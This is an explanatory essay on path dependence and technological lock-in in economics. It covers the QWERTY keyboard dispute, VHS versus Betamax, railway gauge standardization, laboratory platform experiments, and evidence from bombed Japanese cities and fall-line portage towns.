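In the ergonomic studies that Liebowitz and Margolis cited in 1990, typing on Dvorak was on average 2.3, 5 and 6.2 per cent faster than on QWERTY. Liebowitz and Margolis saw no clear advantage in these results. The economist Neil Kay disagreed in *Separating Myth from Probability* (2011), pointing out that firms normally compete over margins of this size, and that a standard 5 per cent better than its rival ought to win unless something is blocking it.

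Both readings can be right, because the value of a faster layout depends on who is choosing. If an experienced typist loses 100 hours of work in retraining and then types 5 per cent faster, she needs another 2,000 hours of typing, about a year of full-time work, to make up the lost output. With a 2.3 per cent advantage she would need over 4,300 hours. Few employers would think that worthwhile for staff who might leave, but a beginner could learn the faster layout without losing those hours if enough offices had the right machines. A small loss can therefore persist for a century even when every individual chooses sensibly.

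A large loss from staying with QWERTY is much harder to explain. Liebowitz and Margolis calculated that if retraining paid for itself in ten days, it would do so at least 23 times in a year, and they doubted that big employers would ignore such a return. A firm would lose money only if a typist left within a fortnight, so David's point that typists could leave with their new skill does not answer this objection. An employer with a large typing pool could also convert its machines and retrain its staff without waiting for anyone else. Businesses' failure to adopt Dvorak is therefore good evidence against the Navy's result, though not against an advantage of 2 or 5 per cent.

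### Rival keyboards in the nineteenth century

Liebowitz and Margolis also disputed the history. Popular accounts, though not David's article, give great weight to a typing contest in Cincinnati on 25 July 1888. Frank McGurrin, supposedly the only touch typist of the time, used a Remington to beat Louis Taub, who hunted for the keys on a Caligraph, a rival machine with a different layout. According to these accounts, QWERTY won because McGurrin happened to have learned on a Remington.

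The *New York Times* reported many such contests in 1888 and 1889. In New York, a few days after Cincinnati, McGurrin won with 95.8 words a minute, but May Orr managed 95.2 and M. Grant 93.8. The following February, in Brooklyn, Thomas Osborne typed 142 words a minute for five minutes on a Caligraph, and George McBride typed 129 on the same make while blindfolded. McGurrin was therefore not the only typist who had memorised a keyboard, and touch typing was not confined to QWERTY. This weakens David's claim that the two were closely connected at the start.

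Manufacturers with other layouts also had a real chance to win. In the 1880s and 1890s they were mostly selling to offices that had no typists yet, and they could train beginners and find them jobs. Liebowitz and Margolis infer from these manufacturers' failure that their keyboards offered no real advantage. But the contest results do not show that QWERTY was better, since some of the fastest speeds came from a rival machine. Speeds also depended on the typist, the mechanism and the type of test, not just the layout. This evidence does not establish why the other layouts lost.

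Liebowitz and Margolis also had a broader complaint about the theory. According to Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021), they called David's view of the market a "sterile model of competition" with little or no place for entrepreneurs, who in reality can rent out products, offer guarantees or sell at a loss to win early customers. Arthur's model leaves out owners too, but typewriter firms did have such options, and one of the cheapest was to give up their own layout. Liebowitz and Margolis report that resoldering a machine to a new keyboard cost only $5 in the 1930s, which they take as evidence that switching was easy. But typists needed 100 hours or more to retrain, and David's explanation depends on machines being easier to convert than typists were to retrain.

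### David's reply

For years David declined to debate the keyboard with his critics because he thought its efficiency was not the point. When he did answer them, in the conference paper *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!* (David, 1999), he argued mainly about what each side had to prove.

The economic historian Deirdre McCloskey had asked why an insurance company with 3,000 typists had not found it profitable to adopt a better keyboard. David considered this test circular, because it assumes that markets would have corrected any failure. He argued that economic theory gives no general reason to expect an efficient outcome where network effects and learning are strong, so those who believe QWERTY is the best available layout should have to show it. He also thought it a mistake to look only at keyboards in use today. The calculation should include any money people have spent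 over the decades on coping with a poor standard, as well as the differences between layouts on manual typewriters of various ages.

The point about past costs is sound, but nobody in the dispute has added them up. The argument about the burden of proof only partly supports David's position. He had called QWERTY the "wrong system", but a lack of theoretical grounds for thinking the market chose well does not show that it chose badly. His reply gave no new typing data and did not defend the Navy experiment.

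David clarified that a choice can be a historical accident even if the person making it had good reasons, provided that those reasons gave no significant weight to the consequences that later mattered. Sholes could have designed the layout with great care for his own machine, and its place on modern computers would still be an accident in this sense. David also denied that path dependence requires an inefficient result, since a process may have several equally good possible outcomes. He described the keyboard and railway gauge as useful illustrations rather than typical cases, because most technologies and institutions are disturbed more often.

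### The origin of the layout

Kay examined the mechanism of Sholes's typewriter, which had 44 typebars hanging in a circle. Neighbouring typebars were the most likely to jam. Typebars for the top two rows of keys alternated around one half of the circle, and those for the bottom two rows alternated around the other half. E and R, which are side by side on the keyboard, therefore had a bar for a number or punctuation mark between them. But there were only 18 such bars for 26 letters, so some letters had to be neighbours. In the QWERTY layout, the typebar for A was next to the one for Q, and the typebars for SZCDXFVGBHNJ were next to one another in that order. Kay observed that English words rarely contain any of the neighbouring pairs in that run.

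He then counted how often a typist copying a whole book would use two neighbouring typebars in succession. Kay repeated the exercise with a later Remington and included the Dvorak layout in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY* (2013). The table's Dvorak figure for Mark Twain's book comes from *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Galbraith and Kay, 2025).

| Layout | Twain, *Life on the Mississippi* (Sholes's machine) | Dickens, *A Tale of Two Cities* (Remington No. 7, 1896) |
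|---|---|---|
| QWERTY | 146 | 158 |
| Dvorak | 2,358 | 5,099 |
| Alphabetical | 5,599 | 9,649 |

Twain's typist would have typed a pair of letters with neighbouring typebars about once in 1,000 words on QWERTY, and about once in 26 on the alphabetical layout. QWERTY did better because only rare pairs were neighbours. Kay showed that the alphabetical layout already separated the most common pairs, and that random placement would have had a better than even chance of separating a dozen of them. This is evidence against the common story that Sholes took a list of the most frequent letter pairs and moved their typebars apart.

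Kay at first took his results as support for David and Arthur, because a layout designed for a temporary problem had outlasted it. By 2013 he was arguing that QWERTY had succeeded on technical merit rather than by historical accident, and that it would win again if history were rerun. Galbraith and Kay go further and describe the layout as part of a deliberate commercial strategy. They examined about 600 letters and documents from Densmore's circle and found only a few minor references to the keyboard, which they interpret as a sign that the partners were protecting a trade secret. Sholes's 1878 patent shows the layout in a drawing but does not claim it. The lack of discussion is weak evidence of secrecy, however, because the partners would also have said little about the layout if they had thought it unimportant. Densmore wrote in November 1872 that the latest change of keyboard made little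 or no difference, although he thought it "better to have them all alike".

Kay's counts make it very unlikely that Sholes arranged the typebars at random, but they do not show that the same mechanical problem would always have led to QWERTY. Twelve letters (W, E, R, T, Y, U, I, O, P, M, L and K) had no other letter beside them on Sholes's machine. Sholes could have rearranged those twelve among their own positions in about 479 million ways without adding a neighbouring pair. Avoiding jams therefore explains why certain letters are apart, but not why the top row begins with QWERTY. A rerun of history might also have begun with a machine like Crandall's, which had no typebars to jam.

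Arthur responded to Kay in *Research Policy* in 2013 and, according to Kay, remarked that QWERTY had become the focus of a proxy war over the role of government in the economy. Arthur's model, though, does not require the winning keyboard to be a poor one.

Stephen Margolis, commenting on Kay's article in the same journal, suggested trying the method on French and German texts. Kay did, and concluded that the French, German and Italian variants of QWERTY each suited their own language well. German makers, for example, swapped Y and Z, which changed the neighbours of A and S in the circle of typebars. So manufacturers could still move a few letters when they entered a new market with few trained typists, though they kept most of the American layout.

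The Japanese researchers Koichi and Motoko Yasuoka reject the typebar-jamming account. They argue that the layout developed from the needs of telegraph operators, who used early typewriters to take down messages in Morse code and had to keep pace with the sender. The disagreement was still unresolved in 2025, according to Language Log's *QWERTY forever*. Kay's counts can't settle it, because they measure how well the layout avoided jams, not what Sholes intended. No known document explains his reasons. The popular belief that Sholes wanted to slow typists down fits poorly with the Yasuokas' account and with the letters that Galbraith and Kay read, in which he and his partners were often concerned with speed.

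### Persistence, loss and accident

Both sides of this dispute agree that QWERTY has persisted. It has outlasted typebars and typewriters, and it remains in use even though changing a keyboard's layout has become much easier. The Apple IIc already had a switch for Dvorak in the 1980s. Galbraith and Kay look for reasons other than path dependence for QWERTY's survival on computers. But the remaining obstacle to switching is the one David thought most important, the need to retrain the typist.

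The better studies suggest that QWERTY reduces typing speed by a few per cent at most, and they do not establish even that much. The keyboard is therefore weak evidence that markets commonly lock in bad technologies, although it remains a good example of a standard that is hard to leave.

Whether the layout was an accident depends partly on what "accident" means. Sholes had practical reasons for the arrangement, whether they concerned typebars or telegraph operators, so he did not choose it at random. But he was solving the problems of one machine, and the decisions of manufacturers, typists, schools and employers made the layout standard some twenty years later. QWERTY meets four of the five conditions listed earlier: open alternatives, reinforcement, costly reversal for trained typists, and survival through several changes of technology. It does not meet the condition that a few actors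 made a choice that settled the outcome, because the few people who designed the layout had no power to make it the standard.

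## When lock-in is an avoidable error

The keyboard dispute mixed up whether a choice persists with whether anyone loses by it. Liebowitz and Margolis (1995), in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, tried to separate the two by sorting path-dependent outcomes into three degrees, based on whether anyone loses by the outcome, what people knew when they chose, and whether they could have done better.

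### Three degrees of path dependence

A hypothetical town must choose between two heating systems, X and Y. Once it has laid the pipes, switching to the other costs 60.

- First degree: both systems are worth 100 to the town. It tosses a coin, gets X and keeps it for fifty years. The toss has a lasting effect, but nobody loses by it.
- Second degree: the best estimates put X at 100 and Y at 80, so the town builds X. Later research shows that Y would have been worth 150. The town regrets its choice but could not have known better, and a change would now cost 60 to gain 50.
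- Third degree: the town's engineer knows from the start that Y is worth 150 and X only 100. Households sign up one by one for whichever system their neighbours seem to be joining, and X wins. A public meeting costing 5 would have brought everyone to Y, so the town has thrown away 45.

The third case is a remediable error, a bad outcome that people could have avoided, or could still correct, through a feasible arrangement known at the time. The second case would be a remediable error if changing systems cost only 30 and the town knew this but did nothing.

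Liebowitz and Margolis took the test from the economist Oliver Williamson. It is strict because the cost of the arrangement counts too. If the meeting had cost 70, X would have been the town's best option. Liebowitz and Margolis regard first- and second-degree cases as ordinary, because any economy inherits buildings, skills, laws and grudges, and some durable choices are bound to look wrong later. In their view, only third-degree cases conflict with the standard economic picture, in which rational people reach efficient results.

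### Why such errors should be rare in markets

They tested Arthur's theory on one of his tables. Technology A is worth 10 to each of the first ten adopters, and its value per adopter rises by 1 with each later group of ten. Technology B starts at 4 and rises by 3 with each group. As in the earlier example with identical adopters, everyone chooses A, although 100 adopters would get a total of 1,750 from B and only 1,450 from A.

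Liebowitz and Margolis ask who knows these numbers. If nobody does, the loss is second-degree at most. If everybody does, and each person's payoff depends on the final number of users, everyone can see that B is better for a group of more than thirty. But nobody has a reason to leave either A or B once the others have chosen it, so people still need some reason to expect the others to choose B. A third-degree error requires that somebody knows B is better but fails to make money from that knowledge, while the adopters see only the next payoff.

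Their example of how to make money from it is land. Suppose A and B are sites where firms benefit from being near one another. The first ten firms lose 6 each by choosing B, and the next ten lose 3 each. If A's owner does nothing, B's owner can capture the whole cluster for a little over 90, paid out as cheap long leases, new roads or cash, and recover it from later tenants' rents. If A's owner fights back, B's owner can still outbid him, because the cluster is worth 300 more at B. (Liebowitz and Margolis put B's total at 2,090, but the payoffs in Arthur's table add up to 1,750.)

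Patents, copyrights and control of a key component let people own a technology. Someone who sees that a neglected technology is better can buy it at a price that reflects everyone else's low opinion of it, then sell below cost until it catches on. The leases and guarantees that typewriter makers could have offered similarly move the risk from early adopters to the person who is confident in the technology.

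The argument is convincing where somebody can own the better option and charge for its benefits. Lewin's (2001) *The Market Process and the Economics of QWERTY*, a mostly favourable review of the two economists' work, points out that a network's owner has an incentive to consider how much each new member benefits the others. Nobody is in that position in an unowned network, like those in Arthur's model.

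Legal rights can also block a remedy. British railways hauled coal in small, antiquated wagons until the middle of the twentieth century. According to Puffert, the historian Peter Scott estimated that modern wagons would have cut operating costs by about 56 per cent and earned a social return of about 24 per cent a year. But the collieries owned many of the wagons, and regulation obliged the railways either to carry them at set rates or to pay heavy compensation. The railways would also have saved little until they replaced a large share of the fleet. The small wagons disappeared only after the state nationalised the railways and the collieries. Va Nee Van Vleck has defended them as a cheap way to deliver coal in small lots, and Scott did not work out what it would have cost to change the law earlier. Puffert therefore does not call this a proven third-degree case, though it is the best candidate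 he offers.

### VHS and Betamax

Home video recorders seemed to fit Arthur's theory well. Owners gained from using the same format as the people they swapped tapes with, and rental shops stocked more films in the more common format. Arthur used the case in 1990 to illustrate positive feedback. He added that if Betamax was technically superior, as many people claimed, the market had not made the best choice.

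Liebowitz and Margolis tell a different history. Sony began selling Betamax in April 1975, with cassettes that recorded for one hour. A year later it met two other Japanese firms, Matsushita and its subsidiary JVC, to compare machines. JVC's VHS recorder was so similar that Sony's team thought it was a copy. The machines differed mainly in the size of the cassette. Sony wanted one as small as a paperback so that people could carry it around, while JVC wanted two hours of recording. A Matsushita machine that recorded for thirty minutes had already failed.

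Sony had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years, and soon announced a two-hour Betamax. But RCA, which was thinking of selling Matsushita's recorders, wanted one that could tape a whole football game, about three hours. Six weeks later Matsushita had a working four-hour model. RCA launched it in the summer of 1977 at $1,000, and Zenith, Sony's American partner, cut its price to $996. Within months VHS was outselling Betamax. By mid-1979 it was ahead by more than two to one in the United States, and by 1984 every manufacturer except Sony had adopted it.

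The evidence also doesn't support the claim that Betamax had the better picture. Running a tape more slowly gives a longer recording but a worse picture, so the bigger VHS cassette, which held more tape, allowed a better combination of recording time and picture quality. Of four *Consumer Reports* reviews, two found the VHS picture better, one preferred Betamax and one saw no difference.

So the VHS victory over Betamax is not a case of lock-in to a worse product, and it shows that owners of a rival technology can overturn an early lead. It is weaker support for the general claim that markets find the better option, because buyers could judge recording time before they paid. Positive feedback also contributed to the result. Michael Cusumano and two co-authors, whose study Puffert summarises, found that manufacturers and distributors increasingly backed VHS because they saw others backing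 it. JVC had also recruited more partners than Sony, and the VHS group had quickly built a large manufacturing capacity. Video rental grew too late to explain the VHS lead, but it helps explain why Sony eventually gave up on Betamax.

Liebowitz and Margolis think a Betamax win might have done no great harm, since Betamax could record for up to five hours by the early 1980s. If Sony had chosen a bigger cassette at the outset, its head start might well have been enough for Betamax to win.

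### David's reply

Economists say a market fails when it leaves people worse off than some other feasible arrangement would. David (1997) argued in *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics* that path dependence is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for market failure. Arthur's island shows that it is not sufficient. It is not necessary because a factory that pollutes a river without paying for the damage is a market failure whatever its history.

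David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'*, also criticized the three degrees themselves, because they grade outcomes by efficiency, whereas path dependence is a property of the process that leads to them. He thought the third degree was defined so that almost no cases could fit it. It describes people who stay where they are even though they would all gain by moving, after covering every cost of negotiation and compensation. Rational people would already have moved, so a failure to find such cases reveals little about history. He also complained that Liebowitz and Margolis left out Williamson's distinction between remedies that private parties can arrange and remedies that need the state, which matters in the case of the coal wagons.

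David's most important objection, which he had also raised about the keyboard, concerns the money people spend coping with earlier choices. Suppose the town in the second-degree case could change systems for 40. It would do so, because it would gain 50, and no remediable error would remain. But it would have spent 40 on a change it would never have needed had it known more at the start. David's example is the millennium bug, the two-digit dates that threatened to make software malfunction in 2000. Spending on repairs to old programs looked like productive investment, but he thought some of it was a deferred cost of earlier decisions.

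As with Sholes's keyboard, the people who make such decisions usually have good reasons but don't consider what others will build on their choices. The IBM engineers rushing out a personal computer, for instance, did not ask how much memory it would take to run a word processor, a spreadsheet and a network connection together. They rightly pass a test of remediability, but later users still had to work within the memory limit they set.

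Liebowitz and Margolis could correctly answer that nobody can act on knowledge that does not exist. Their test is the right one for a government deciding whether to overturn an existing standard, but it is less useful to someone about to set a new standard, who can still influence how expensive a mistake will be.

### Choosing before anyone knows

The argument that markets remove avoidable errors works only if somebody can recognise the better option. Under deep uncertainty, when people cannot attach reliable probabilities to the possible outcomes, nobody can confidently buy up the neglected technology. Competition then does nothing to prevent second-degree regret, which can be as large and last as long as the third-degree kind.

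Nuclear power may be an example. Robin Cowan, an economist whose work Puffert describes, argued that the light-water reactor became dominant because its developers adapted it from submarine power plants and rushed it into civilian use during the Cold War, when demonstrating peaceful nuclear technology mattered more than finding the most efficient design. Engineers then learned so much about it that it remained the rational choice for new plants. Cowan thought other designs might have proved better with equal development, but nobody could have been sure of that in the 1950s.

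In such situations, David advises keeping options open for longer than impatient buyers and sellers would like. He thought governments should improve the information on which everyone chooses rather than pick winners. A variation on the town's choice shows when delay is worthwhile. Suppose X is certain to be worth 100, while Y has a 40 per cent chance of being worth 150 and a 60 per cent chance of being worth 50. Y is worth 90 on average, so a town that must commit now takes X.

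| Policy | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Commit to X; changing later costs 60 | 100 |
| Wait until Y's value is known, at a cost of 10 | 110 |
| Commit to X; changing later costs 20 | 112 |

Waiting is worth up to 20 here, because it lets the town choose Y if Y turns out well. But if changing is cheap, the town does better still by starting with X and switching later if necessary. Uncertainty is therefore most dangerous when reversal is costly. Under deep uncertainty the town would not know the 40 per cent figure, so it could not calculate the value of waiting, but the same reasons for caution would apply.

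Waiting also has limits as a policy. David acknowledged that it deprives the present generation of benefits, and that the right delay depends on how quickly information arrives. Sometimes information comes only from using a technology. In another of Cowan's models, each trial improves a technology and reveals more about its merits, so a society learns nothing about those merits by waiting.

Second-degree losses matter most for choices made in ignorance, but they are also the hardest to document, even afterwards. Lewin objects that judgements of efficiency in such cases rest on comparisons with futures that nobody can know. Liebowitz and Margolis similarly argue that nobody can confirm or refute the claim that electric cars would be better today if manufacturers had persisted with them since 1900.

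### How technical lock-ins end

Railway gauge is a useful case because many countries faced the same problem and not all escaped it. According to Puffert (2000), in *The Standardization of Track Gauge on North American Railways, 1830-1890*, builders introduced four gauges between 1830 and 1832, all within 3½ inches of one another. Several engineers had visited Stephenson's Liverpool and Manchester Railway and concluded that only the approximate width mattered. Ohio got its gauge of 4 feet 10 inches after the promoters of one line, reportedly taken with a locomotive's novel whistle, bought the engine ready-made and laid track to fit it. Other builders later chose much broader gauges for what they thought would be self-contained systems. By the mid-1860s the eastern half of the continent had nine regions, each with its own prevailing gauge. From an average point on the network, a train could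 reach only about 18 per cent of the mileage without a break of gauge.

Whether this was an avoidable error depends on whose knowledge counts. In January 1832 an unsigned writer in the *American Rail-road Journal* predicted that the lines would meet and that their differences would cause "an infinitude of vexations, transfers and delays". The writer thought a law in two or three of the main states would probably be enough to produce uniformity. On that evidence, the error could have been remedied at very little cost. Puffert instead blames imperfect foresight, because neither the railways nor their potential regulators recognized what the writer had.

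Railways first coped with differences in gauge by using converters, which are devices or practices that let incompatible systems work together. They laid a third rail so that trains of two gauges could use one route, lifted carriages and wagons from one set of wheels to another, or fitted wheels with extra-wide treads. Some converters worked badly. Canada's Grand Trunk Railway tried adjustable wheels from 1869 and soon gave up on them. Wide treads let trains run on both the Ohio and the Stephenson gauge, but the cars swayed and damaged the track. Converters were most useful for helping a railway change to another gauge. The Erie Railroad, which had a six-foot gauge, finished adding a third rail to its main line in 1878. This allowed more than 20 branch companies to change over at their own pace, and the Erie could use its old locomotives until they wore out.

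Railroads completed the standardization of gauge by coordinating. Growing traffic between the Midwest and the coast made breaks of gauge more expensive, and companies that stood to gain from a common gauge paid others to help. The New York Central and Michigan Central bore much of the cost of a third rail across southern Ontario in 1865 and 1866. The Pennsylvania Railroad leased lines across Ohio in 1869 and changed the gauge at its own initiative. Liebowitz and Margolis would predict private remedies of this kind.

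The South kept its five-foot gauge longest. After several lines on its edge had converted, the remaining large companies agreed in February 1886 to convert together, so that none would lose its connections to the others. On 31 May and 1 June their workers shifted the rails on over 13,000 miles of track. The job cost only an estimated $150 a mile, including the work on rolling stock, because in most places a crew just had to pull up the spikes, push one rail inwards and spike it down again. By 1890 trains from an average point on the continental network could reach 90 per cent of it without a change of gauge.

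In *Path Dependence in Spatial Networks*, Puffert (2001) found that how easily railways could change gauge depended on timing. The Netherlands and the German state of Baden gave up their broad gauges in the 1850s, when they had little track to change. Britain's Great Western Railway, whose rails were seven feet apart, took from 1868 to 1892 to convert. Spain had little traffic with the rest of Europe until its network had grown large, and an estimated cost of $5 billion has since deterred it from converting. When it renews track, it now lays sleepers that can take either gauge, which will make a later change cheaper. Wherever countries have unified their gauges, they have settled on one of the earliest, so choices made in the 1830s still have influence even where railways have converted.

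A new technology can end a lock-in without any agreement among existing users, but it has to be much better than the established one because it starts with no users. The advantage it needs grows with the established technology's lead, as the subsidy did in Arthur's model. David's example is microwave transmission, which in the 1950s began to undermine the regulatory system that had developed around American telephone lines and eventually led to the break-up of AT&T. He warned that such cases do not mean every bad lock-in will end soon, because innovations this large do not reach every industry all the time.

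## Experiments and historical shocks that test for lock-in

Railway gauges, keyboards and video recorders each have a single history. The historical record would look the same whether QWERTY would win in ninety-nine reruns out of a hundred or in only one. Archival research can show that people considered other options or that a rival came close, but not how often the rival would have won. Testing the strong claim about path dependence, that history could have settled differently, requires another kind of evidence.

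Researchers can test for lock-in in two ways. In an experiment, they can run the same process many times from the same starting point and see whether the results differ. Outside the laboratory, they can look for a shock that fundamentals did not cause and that left them unchanged. If only one outcome is stable, it should return after the shock ends, as the lead does between reflecting barriers in Arthur's model. If several are stable and the shock was big enough to carry the process past an absorbing barrier, the outcome should stay where the shock left it. A return does not show that only one outcome is stable, because the shock may have been too small.

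### Competing platforms in the laboratory

Hossain and Morgan (2009), in *The Quest for QWERTY*, tested whether an inferior platform with a head start could hold a market. A platform connects two types of user, as an auction site connects buyers and sellers. Players formed groups of four, two of each type, and all four chose a platform simultaneously in each of 15 periods. Only one platform was open for the first five periods. Players earned more when more players of the other type chose their platform, and less when the other player of their own type did, because the two then competed.

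Heggedal and Helland (2014), in *Platform Selection in the Lab*, repeated the experiment and reported the payoffs. In one version, platform A charges 2 for access and platform B charges 5. Their payoff table shows what a player earns after paying the fee.

| Where the players are | Payoff on A | Payoff on B |
|---|---|---|
| All four on the same platform | 9 | 7 |
| One player of each type on each platform | 7 | 5 |
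| One player alone on a platform | 1 | 1 |

Everyone is better off if all four players are on A. But if all four are on B, a player who moves to A alone earns 1 instead of 7, so in theory the group could be stuck on B.

In Hossain and Morgan's experiment, 80 participants formed 20 groups at a time, and each person played in three markets. All 60 markets tipped to a single platform, and it was always the better one. HKUST (2010), the Hong Kong university where Hossain worked, reported that a better platform that arrived late and cost more took four periods to reach 90 per cent of the market, and then stayed there. A worse platform that arrived late attracted some players for two periods before they went back. Hossain and Morgan concluded that the danger of QWERTY outcomes "lies more in the minds of theorists than in the reality of the marketplace".

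That conclusion is much broader than the experiment. Bozzo (2009), a blogger who had worked with Arthur's model, pointed out that the payoffs do not grow with the total number of past adoptions and the same two players of each type are present in every period. The experiment therefore lacks the accumulating returns and random order of arrival that produce lock-in in Arthur's model. (Bozzo also wrote that the game had only one equilibrium, which the table contradicts.) Players could also change platform every period for no more than the usual fee. The result is good evidence that expectations alone do not lock in four people who can reconsider every few minutes, but it is little evidence about typists who need 100 hours to retrain.

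Even within these limits, the result was fragile. Heggedal and Helland ran the original game with 48 Norwegian business students and got almost the same outcome as Hossain and Morgan. They then gave another 60 students a version with one payoff changed. A player who was the only one of their type on B, with both players of the other type there, now earned 19 instead of 8. Nobody earns this amount once the market has settled, and the change does not alter anyone's best response to the others' choices, so standard theory predicts no effect. They made a matching change in a second version of the game, in which B was the better platform.

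In the last market of each session, the better platform won between 93 and 99 per cent of choices with the original payoffs, but only between 24 and 51 per cent with the changed payoffs. A head start also mattered, because with the same changed payoffs the better platform won 51 per cent in groups where it had opened first and 24 per cent in groups that began on the worse one. Heggedal and Helland attribute both results to a simple kind of learning, in which people repeat choices that have paid them well.

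They do not regard these failures as QWERTY outcomes, because most of the groups never settled on one platform. Players switched platforms 27 per cent of the time from one period to the next, compared with 4 per cent in the original game. But their market-by-market figures are less clear-cut. In three of the fifteen groups, the better platform got at most 10 per cent of choices over the last ten periods, so all four players must have been on the worse platform together in at least six of them. The outcome in those groups did look like lock-in, at least while the game lasted.

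Hossain, Minor and Morgan (2011), in *Competing Matchmakers*, also found that markets tip to the more efficient platform when platforms differ mainly in quality. According to Heggedal and Helland, the exception was a version of the experiment in which the worse platform was the safer choice for someone unsure what others would do. The better platform's share then stayed around 50 to 60 per cent.

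### Parallel music markets

A music experiment published in 2006 is closer to Arthur's model, because people arrived one after another and could see what earlier participants had chosen. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, and offered them 48 songs by unknown bands. Participants could listen to a song, rate it from one to five stars and then download it.

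Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others also saw how many times earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly divided this second group into eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting from zero, so that the same history ran eight times. The choices of the people who saw no counts gave a separate measure of each song's quality, or at least of how much this audience liked it.

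Salganik and colleagues did this twice. In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, they appeared in a single column with the most downloaded at the top, which made the choices of others much harder to ignore. Three results followed from the comparison:

- Popular songs were more popular, and unpopular songs less so, in all eight worlds than among people who chose independently. The gap was wider in the second experiment.
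- The same song's market share differed more between worlds than it did between random halves of the independent group. This difference also grew in the second experiment.
- Quality set limits without deciding the result. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other outcome was possible.

A second group, of 2,930 people with markedly different demographics and preferences, later produced similar results.

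The eight worlds are direct evidence that more than one outcome was possible and that small early differences affected which one occurred. Research on the keyboard could never establish this. The worlds also show how misleading a single history can be. Within any one world, people appeared to agree about which songs were good, and a critic could have explained the top song's success after the fact, but that explanation would have failed in another world.

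The differences among the eight worlds do not amount to lock-in, though. No song took over a whole market, as a technology does beyond an absorbing barrier, and a listener could choose an unpopular song without losing anything. *Leading the Herd Astray* (Salganik and Watts, 2008) reports a later experiment in which 12,207 participants saw an inverted popularity ranking, with the least popular songs apparently at the top. For most songs the false popularity became real, but the very best songs recovered in the long run.

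### Bombed cities that came back

Cities offer a test on a larger scale because they also have increasing returns. Firms gain from being near customers, suppliers and skilled workers, so a chance lead could in principle decide which of two towns becomes a metropolis. Davis and Weinstein's *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (2002) used the American bombing of Japan to test whether a large temporary shock could change which cities were big.

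Allied bombing destroyed almost half the buildings in the 66 targeted Japanese cities, killed 300,000 people and left 40 per cent of residents homeless. Yet about four-fifths of the 303 cities in the sample suffered almost no damage, often for reasons unrelated to their economic prospects. Kyoto was spared for its historical significance, and Sapporo was largely out of range. Nagasaki was bombed because cloud hid Kokura, the primary target. Most of the heavy attacks came in the last five months of the war.

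Davis and Weinstein wrote the logarithm of city i's share of the population as a fixed size for that city plus a temporary disturbance:

s(i, t) = Ω(i) + ε(i, t)

ε(i, t + 1) = ρ·ε(i, t) + ν(i, t + 1)

Here ν is a new shock, and ρ is the proportion of an old one that survives into the next period. A shock is permanent if ρ is 1 and gone by the next period if ρ is 0. A city's growth after the war should then equal (ρ − 1) times its wartime shock, plus unrelated influences. They estimated ρ by comparing growth in 1947–1960 with the part of growth in 1940–1947 that deaths and destroyed buildings could account for.

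The estimate of ρ − 1, where −1 means full recovery, was −1.05, so the typical bombed city had regained its relative size by 1960. Allowing for how fast each city had been growing before the war changed the estimate to −0.76, which means a city that had lost 20 per cent of its share would still have been about 5 per cent short. By 1965 the figure was −1.03, and the shock had disappeared. Government reconstruction money explains little of the recovery. The cities that suffered most grew by between 55 and 96 per cent, and the money accounted for less than one percentage point of that growth.

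Many of the people who returned were refugees who may have been attached to the city and not to its economic advantages, so their return is a weaker test than it seems. Hiroshima and Nagasaki are better tests. The bombs immediately killed about 21 per cent of Hiroshima's population and 8.5 per cent of Nagasaki's, other Japanese feared radiation, and similar cities nearby could easily have taken over the two cities' business. Both returned to their pre-war growth trends, though Hiroshima did so somewhat more slowly than other cities. Hiroshima's completely destroyed centre recovered within five years, and the city regained its old layout.

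Davis and Weinstein's *A Search for Multiple Equilibria in Urban Industrial Structure* (2004) extended the test to eight manufacturing industries in 114 cities and found no support for the idea that an industry could settle in any of several places. Evidence from other wars is mostly similar. According to Broadstreet's *Legacies of Wartime Destruction*, West German cities recovered much as Japanese ones had, but East German cities did not. East Germany also acquired a new economic system after 1945, so the bombing may not explain the difference.

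Davis and Weinstein attribute the recovery mainly to geography. Access to the sea, rivers and a large plain has always been useful, and bombing doesn't take it away. Their evidence goes back 8,000 years. Across 39 Japanese regions, population density in 1600 had a correlation of 0.76 with density in 1998, although the population had grown about tenfold and the economy had changed greatly. They allow that increasing returns may help explain how concentrated the population is. The share living in the five largest regions rose from 18 per cent in 1872 to 41 per cent in 1998.

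### Portage towns that outlived their purpose

Geography cannot explain why a town stays large after losing the natural advantage that created it. Bleakley and Lin (2012), in *Portage and Path Dependence*, found many such towns in the United States. These towns grew up at rapids, where early river traders had to unload and carry their goods overland (portage). In the south-east, rivers have their last rapids at the fall line, a geological boundary between the inland Piedmont and the coastal plain. Richmond, Augusta and Washington all grew up on this line.

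Canals, locks and railways then removed the need to unload cargo at the fall line. In census records for 51 rivers, the average fall-line county's share of its river's water-transport jobs fell from 13.1 per cent in 1880 to 2.6 per cent by 1930. The towns did not shrink towards the size of their neighbours, as they should have if portage had been sustaining them. They reached their present relative density in the early twentieth century, after portage was obsolete, and have not declined since compared with places that were similarly dense.

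The design addresses the possibility that these sites are simply good places for a town. Other points along the same river have the water but not the last rapids, and the land changes gradually across the fall line. Bleakley and Lin also checked places where their explanation predicted a smaller effect or none. Towns with more land upstream had more trade to handle, and they are larger today. In Georgia, Augusta has a large watershed above it, while Louisville, on the Ogeechee, has a small one and is about a tenth of Augusta's size. The Mississippi is so powerful that no rapids form where it crosses the fall line, and no city stands there.

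Bleakley and Lin found little sign that the towns survive on what their founders built. Only a small part of the housing stock dates from before portage became obsolete, and that part is smaller in portage towns than elsewhere. They found no other single inheritance, such as infrastructure or literacy, that explained the towns' size. Their preferred explanation is that people want to live and trade near one another but have little reason to prefer one site on a river to the next. People could therefore expect others to gather where there was already a settlement, just as drivers on Arthur's island expect others to keep to the side already in use.

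"Portage and Path Dependence" suggests that its findings differ from those in Japan because the American coastal plain is flat and has many similar sites, while Japanese sites differ more in their natural advantages. The shocks also differed, since bombs destroyed people and buildings but left a city's natural advantages in place, whereas canals and railways made the American sites' original advantage obsolete without destroying the towns.

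### The airport that did not go back

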